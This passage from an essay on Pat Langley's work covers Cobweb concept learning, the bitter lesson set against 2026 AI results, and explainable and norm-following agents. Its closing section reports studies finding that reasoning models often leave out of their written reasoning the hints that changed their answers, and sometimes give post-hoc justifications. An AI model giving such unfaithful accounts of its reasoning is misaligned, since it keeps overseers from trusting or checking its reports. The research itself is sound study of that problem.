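Here n is the number of child concepts, and P(child) is the share of cases that fall under each. G is the expected number of features guessed correctly, which Cobweb calculates by summing the squared probabilities of all feature values.

Suppose there are two red squares and two green circles. With all four in one group, every color and shape has a probability of one half, so G is 4 × 0.25 = 1. If Cobweb separates the red squares from the green circles, it can guess both features correctly every time, so G is 2 in each group and the utility is (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1)/2 = 0.5. Four groups of one object each also allow perfect guesses, but the gain of 1 is then divided by four, so the utility is only 0.25. Cobweb therefore chooses the two natural categories.

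For language, MacLellan and colleagues treated each word and the four words on either side of it as one case. In their example, "inspector" and "police" end up under one concept because similar words appear around them. The simplest version, Word, counts the neighboring words themselves. Leaf replaces each neighbor with the most specific concept it belongs to, and Path also uses all the broader concepts above that one.

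The researchers tested these versions on sentences from the Sherlock Holmes stories. To make artificial synonyms, they copied each sentence five times and replaced common words with numbered variants, such as "door-1" and "door-2". To make words with several meanings, they kept the common words and numbered all the words around them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Path scored nearly 1 at separating the meanings and Word about 0.25. Word did better at grouping synonyms, while Leaf was close to chance on both.

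Word and Path also recalled synonyms much better than Word2Vec, a neural system from 2013, after training on the same small amount of text. This comparison favored Cobweb, which could use the target word itself, while Word2Vec had to predict it from the surrounding words. The paper also acknowledges that Word2Vec normally trains on far more text.

The experiment is decent evidence that Cobweb can learn something about words quickly. The researchers did not test it against large language models, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it could compete with them. Word also ignores the order of the neighboring words, so it cannot distinguish a cup on a table from a table on a cup, the kind of distinction symbol structures are meant to capture. *Incremental and Data-Efficient Concept Formation to Support Masked Word Prediction* (2024), a later paper without Langley, extended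 the approach to filling in missing words.

### The bitter lesson and the results of 2026

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, made the best-known case for the other side in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into programs, which helps for a while and then holds them back, and that general methods that can use more computing power eventually outperform this approach by a wide margin. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where experts spent years encoding human knowledge and lost to systems that relied on large amounts of search or learning.

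Langley saw faster computers as a distraction that made dumb methods look good, while Sutton saw them as the main reason for progress. Sutton's lesson allows for search, which Langley had always defended. But it counts directly against designing programs around theories of how people think, because Sutton held that the mind is too complex for such theories to capture.

Developments since then have favored Sutton's view. Langley counted proving theorems as a mark of intelligence, and in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Langley also counted extended conversation as a mark of intelligence, and chatbots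 now manage it routinely.

Planning is harder to judge from a single result, but AI agents now complete long projects with many dependent steps. Anthropic described one such project in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had proved in the 1990s.

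These results refute the claim that methods that train on large amounts of data suit only narrow problems. "Idiot savants" is a poor description of a system that can prove a new theorem and then discuss it in plain English. Trained models found the new proof, and nobody had to write down their rules of thumb for them. Langley could still fairly point out that a proof checker manipulates symbols, and that the Logic Theorist was already proposing steps and testing them in 1956.

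Langley's claims about human learning are much better supported. MacLellan and colleagues noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on a sizable portion of the internet and by some estimates cost as much as $12 million to train. Children learn to talk from far fewer words. *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with simulated learners based on cognitive theory, and attributed the simulated learners' advantage largely to several specialized learning mechanisms working together. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) found that language models on their own either failed at its tasks, did not behave like people, or succeeded only with an exorbitant amount of computation.

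The second of these papers only partly supports Langley's position, though. Its own model did match human behavior, and it represents hypotheses in a mix of English and program code, much as he would want, but it uses a large language model to help find them. Large models can also learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, guided by prior knowledge. That meets some of the gauntlet's requirements, although what a model learns this way is normally lost when the conversation ends.

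No reply in print from Langley to the results of 2026 has been confirmed. His coauthor Christopher MacLellan has since combined the two approaches. *CobwebTM* (2026), by Singaravadivelan, Gupta and colleagues, including MacLellan, uses a pretrained neural network to turn each document into numbers, then uses Cobweb to sort the documents into a tree of topics.

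## Langley's views on safe agents: explanation and social norms

Langley wanted AI systems to use knowledge that people can read, and by 2017 trust had become a further reason for this. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, argued that people will not trust robots and self-driving cars that cannot explain their decisions. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, added that such agents must also follow society's unwritten rules while pursuing their goals. He thought agents would not be widely accepted until they could convince people that they "actually share our aims."

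The 2019 paper defines three abilities:

- An agent has explainable agency if it can give, on request, the reasons for its activities.
- It has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible.
- It has justified agency if it follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them.

Norms here include laws, military orders, customs and moral principles. People follow them all the time without stating them as goals. For instance, a hungry person buys food instead of stealing it, and a passenger waits in line for the bus.

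### The drive to the hospital

In Langley's main example, a person drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to the hospital. The driver speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and drives on a sidewalk, but takes care not to hit other cars or lose control on turns. Afterwards, the driver explains that the friend's life seemed to be in danger, and that this mattered more than traffic laws or politeness.

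If the driver said only "I ran the light to save time," that would explain the act without justifying it. The justification is the shared norm that saving a life takes priority over traffic law. Even trying to avoid a crash serves that norm, because a crash would keep the friend from reaching the hospital.

A car that treated every traffic law as absolute would stop at each red light even if its passenger were dying. But a car that can break laws for good reasons might also break them by mistake, for example if it mistook indigestion for an emergency. In 2026 van der Torre, Markovich and Liao likewise argued that an intelligent agent should be able to disobey norms. Their proposed system waives the penalty for a justified exception but punishes a direct violation. The two can look identical on a traffic camera, so somebody has to find out why the car ran the light.

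### How an agent would explain itself

Langley and colleagues imagined a robot that carries out a military mission with little or no human contact, then answers questions at a debriefing. It should be able to explain why it chose its plan over the alternatives, what it did, where events departed from the plan, and what it would have done in other circumstances. Its explanations should use beliefs, goals and activities that are familiar to people.

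In 2019 Langley divided the work behind such answers into four steps. One of his examples is a self-driving car that swerves into another car because it has no other way to avoid a jaywalker. The steps might go like this:

1. **Generate.** The car considers braking, driving straight on and swerving, and predicts what would happen in each case.
2. **Store.** It saves the options, the predictions and its choice in an episodic memory, which is a record of its own experiences.
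3. **Retrieve.** When someone asks why it swerved, it uses the question to find the right record.
4. **Communicate.** It answers that braking would not have saved the pedestrian, and leaves out details that nobody asked for.

The first two steps happen before anyone asks a question. An agent that skips them has no record to consult, so it has to reconstruct its reasons or make them up.

Langley credited two earlier military programs, from 1994 and 2004, with recording their decisions and answering what-if questions. However, the programs reacted to events using knowledge their developers had supplied and did not make their own plans. They could link an action to an objective but could not explain why that action was better than another.

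Langley and colleagues suggested judging an agent's explanations by asking people how clear the answers were and how much they trusted the agent. They also suggested testing whether people who had talked with the agent could predict what it would do next. The prediction test is better because a false explanation can be clear and win people's trust.

Other researchers have taken up the term. Silvia Tulli and David Aha edited *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice*. The book opens with a chapter by Langley and recommends evaluating explanations in studies with human subjects.

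### Norms as rules and as values

A developer who wants an agent to follow norms first has to decide what the norms are about. The norms can specify which actions the agent should or should not take in a given situation, as in Kant's ethics of duty, or how good or bad different outcomes are, as in utilitarianism. Langley cited experiments from 1991 suggesting that people use a mixture of both.

The developer also has to choose a format. Developers usually express duties as logical rules and outcomes as numerical scores, but rules can also describe outcomes, and scores can apply to actions. Langley's example of combining the formats is *Exploring Moral Reasoning in a Cognitive Architecture*, a 2011 paper he wrote with Wayne Iba. It treats moral reasoning as a form of everyday thinking. Rules produce descriptions of a situation, and the Icarus architecture attaches numbers to them.

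In the hospital example, a rule might match any plan that includes running a red light, and a number would represent how bad that is. Suppose a death counts as −1,000, each red light as −5 and driving on the sidewalk as −10. The fast route involves running four red lights and driving on the sidewalk once. It lowers the friend's risk of death from 30 percent to 10 percent.

| Passenger | Obey every law | Take the fast route |
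|---|---|---|
| Ruptured appendix | 0.3 × −1,000 = −300 | (0.1 × −1,000) − 20 − 10 = −130 |
| Sprained ankle | 0 | −20 − 10 = −30 |

The agent breaks the law in the appendix case but not in the ankle case. It can also use the same numbers to explain its choice afterwards, since they show which norms it broke and what it gained by doing so.

This scheme has two weaknesses. The agent's behavior depends on numbers that someone has to choose. The scheme also lets a large enough benefit outweigh any norm, which people who believe in absolute duties would reject. A developer could make some norms hard constraints, but the agent would then have no permissible action when two of them conflicted.

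Langley listed other problems that researchers still had to solve. The importance of a norm can vary with the situation. For example, running a red light may matter less on an empty road. Mitigating factors, by contrast, make a violation more acceptable without making it less serious. Some norms are very general, such as not causing unnecessary emotional harm, and to follow these an agent needs beliefs about other people's minds.

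Progress on using norms in planning seems to have been slow. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) says that researchers had explored it less than other aspects of the problem, had studied it only among artificial agents, and had ignored that norms change.

### A hypothesis about justified agency

Langley proposed that any system with explainable agency and normative agency will also have justified agency. If an agent stores its norms the same way it stores its goals, the mechanisms it uses to explain its goals should be enough to explain its norms.

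Langley pointed out that this is not true by definition. The definition of justified agency makes the other two abilities necessary, but does not make them sufficient. Suppose a car has a filter that deletes illegal routes before its planner sees them. The car follows the law and can explain why it preferred one legal route to another. But if a passenger asks why it did not take an illegal shortcut, it has no answer, because the planner never considered that route. Langley could reply that such a car is not fully explainable. That would save the hypothesis, but might make it true by definition.

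Langley also acknowledged that agency may be more complex than he had assumed, citing Bello and Bridewell's *There Is No Agency Without Attention* (2017). They argued that an agent needs attention to consider how its actions, goals and norms relate without getting distracted, and that this makes strategic violations of norms possible. If they are right, an agent might need a further mechanism before it could behave like the driver in the hospital example.

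Langley proposed to test the hypothesis with lesion studies, which he had recommended for machine learning in 1988. Researchers would make two separate extensions to an existing architecture, one for explaining its activities and one for following norms, and show that each works. Then they would merge the two and ask the combined system to justify itself. If it needed a further part to give acceptable answers, the hypothesis would be false. He suggested simulating a city with traffic signals and pedestrians, or rescue work after a disaster.

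The test is sensible, but its result would depend on the questions and on what counts as an acceptable answer, which the paper does not define. Easy questions might never reveal a gap like the one in the car with the filter.

### PUG and the missing test

PUG, the agent architecture Langley developed after Icarus, was the obvious system to use. The plans he outlined for it at MIT covered norms as well as explanation. *A Unified Formalism for Constructing Embodied Agents* (Langley, Katz and Sridharan, 2023) describes how PUG works, using the example of a simulated robot that must reach a target with two obstacles in the way.

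PUG has four kinds of knowledge. Concepts describe the situation and can match it to different degrees. For example, a robot turned 14 degrees away from an object matches the concept "facing" with a score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Motives assign points to good and bad outcomes, such as 10 for reaching the target and −20 for getting too close to an obstacle. Skills control movement, and processes predict its effects.

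A skill works harder the further the robot is from achieving its aim. The skill for moving to an object sets the speed with this equation:

speed = 0.3 × (1 − match)

If the concept "at the object" matches with a score of 0.518, the speed is 0.3 × 0.482 = 0.145. The robot therefore slows down as it approaches.

PUG also uses heuristic search to plan a robot's movements. It runs these pieces forward in a mental simulation and adds up the points along the way. The direct path scores badly because it hits an obstacle, so PUG adds a step, such as passing the obstacle on the left, and simulates the new path. It keeps making repairs until it can't find an improvement.

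*Motion Planning and Continuous Control in a Unified Cognitive Architecture* (Langley and Katz, 2022) reviews earlier tests of PUG on ten simulated missions, in which a robot delivered sensors to sites near danger areas. In some missions the robot gave up a goal because the side effects would have offset the benefits. A commander would want to ask about such a decision, and PUG's scores contain the reason for it. One limit of the original version was that it could not turn and move forward at the same time, which the 2022 version corrected.

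In principle, norms would fit into PUG fairly easily. The motive that penalizes getting too close to an obstacle could become one that penalizes driving on a sidewalk. But in 2023 Langley and colleagues still described explainable agency as a future ability, which PUG could support if they extended it to store traces of its decisions. They also said that PUG as it stood offered no new abilities, and they had yet to demonstrate it on physical robots. Four years after Langley proposed the hypothesis, PUG still lacked one of the two abilities the test requires. No later run of the test has been confirmed, on PUG or any other system.

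### Whether the real reasons matter

Langley insisted that an explanation must give the reasons an agent actually used, not a plausible story made up afterwards. He concluded that agents should make decisions in ways that are transparent and easy to communicate, and that "opaque policies induced from large training sets will not suffice." He admitted that people's own reports of their reasons are seldom perfect, so this holds machines to a higher standard than people usually meet.

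In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) agree with Langley about made-up explanations. They discuss LIME, a method that explains one decision of an opaque model by fitting a simple model to it. If a bank's model refuses Steve a loan, LIME builds a simple formula that also refuses Steve, then reports how much weight the formula gives to his income and debts. Another applicant would get a different formula, so neither formula describes how the bank's model works.

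They draw the opposite conclusion from Langley, arguing that people can trust a model they can't explain, as long as it is reliable and its results are morally justifiable. Doctors still don't fully understand how acetaminophen relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions behind them. Understanding can even reduce trust. For example, people would stop trusting a transparent formula for allocating donated organs if they saw that it penalized patients who drive red sports cars.

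Babic and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which show that the act was right. An appeals court, for example, reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion, not what really moved the judge. Babic and colleagues think people affected by an algorithm need normative reasons. A patient placed low on a kidney waiting list needs to know whether the ranking is fair, which depends on facts such as medical need and the chance of success.

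This works well for kidneys and painkillers, where an institution can check the results of many similar decisions, but less well for an agent that acts alone in new situations. Suppose the driver in Langley's example had not noticed that his friend was ill and was speeding to get to a movie. Speeding would still have saved the friend's life, so there would have been a good normative reason for it. But the driver's real reason shows that he would also speed with a healthy passenger, and anyone deciding whether to ride with him again would want to know that.

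The comparison with courts also supports Langley's view more than it may seem, because trial courts often have to decide what someone knew or intended. He imagined that justified agents would one day face their final test at trial, where a self-driving car might answer a lawsuit and a military robot might win its court-martial.

Language models have made the question practical, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

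In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues used no planted hints and found much lower rates of a different failure. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and looked for models that consistently gave the same answer to both and argued for it each time. They found this pattern in 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. This method only catches models that contradict themselves, so it can miss a model that answers consistently without giving its real reasons.

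Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the exact figures may no longer apply. But the first study supports Langley's warning that a fluent explanation can omit what drove a decision. Researchers may still find ways to check a model's stated reasons against what happens inside it, so the study does not show that learned systems can never explain themselves. A readable planner would not entirely remove the problem either. For example, a car could truthfully report that it swerved because a pedestrian stepped into the road, even though the part that recognized the pedestrian was an opaque neural network.
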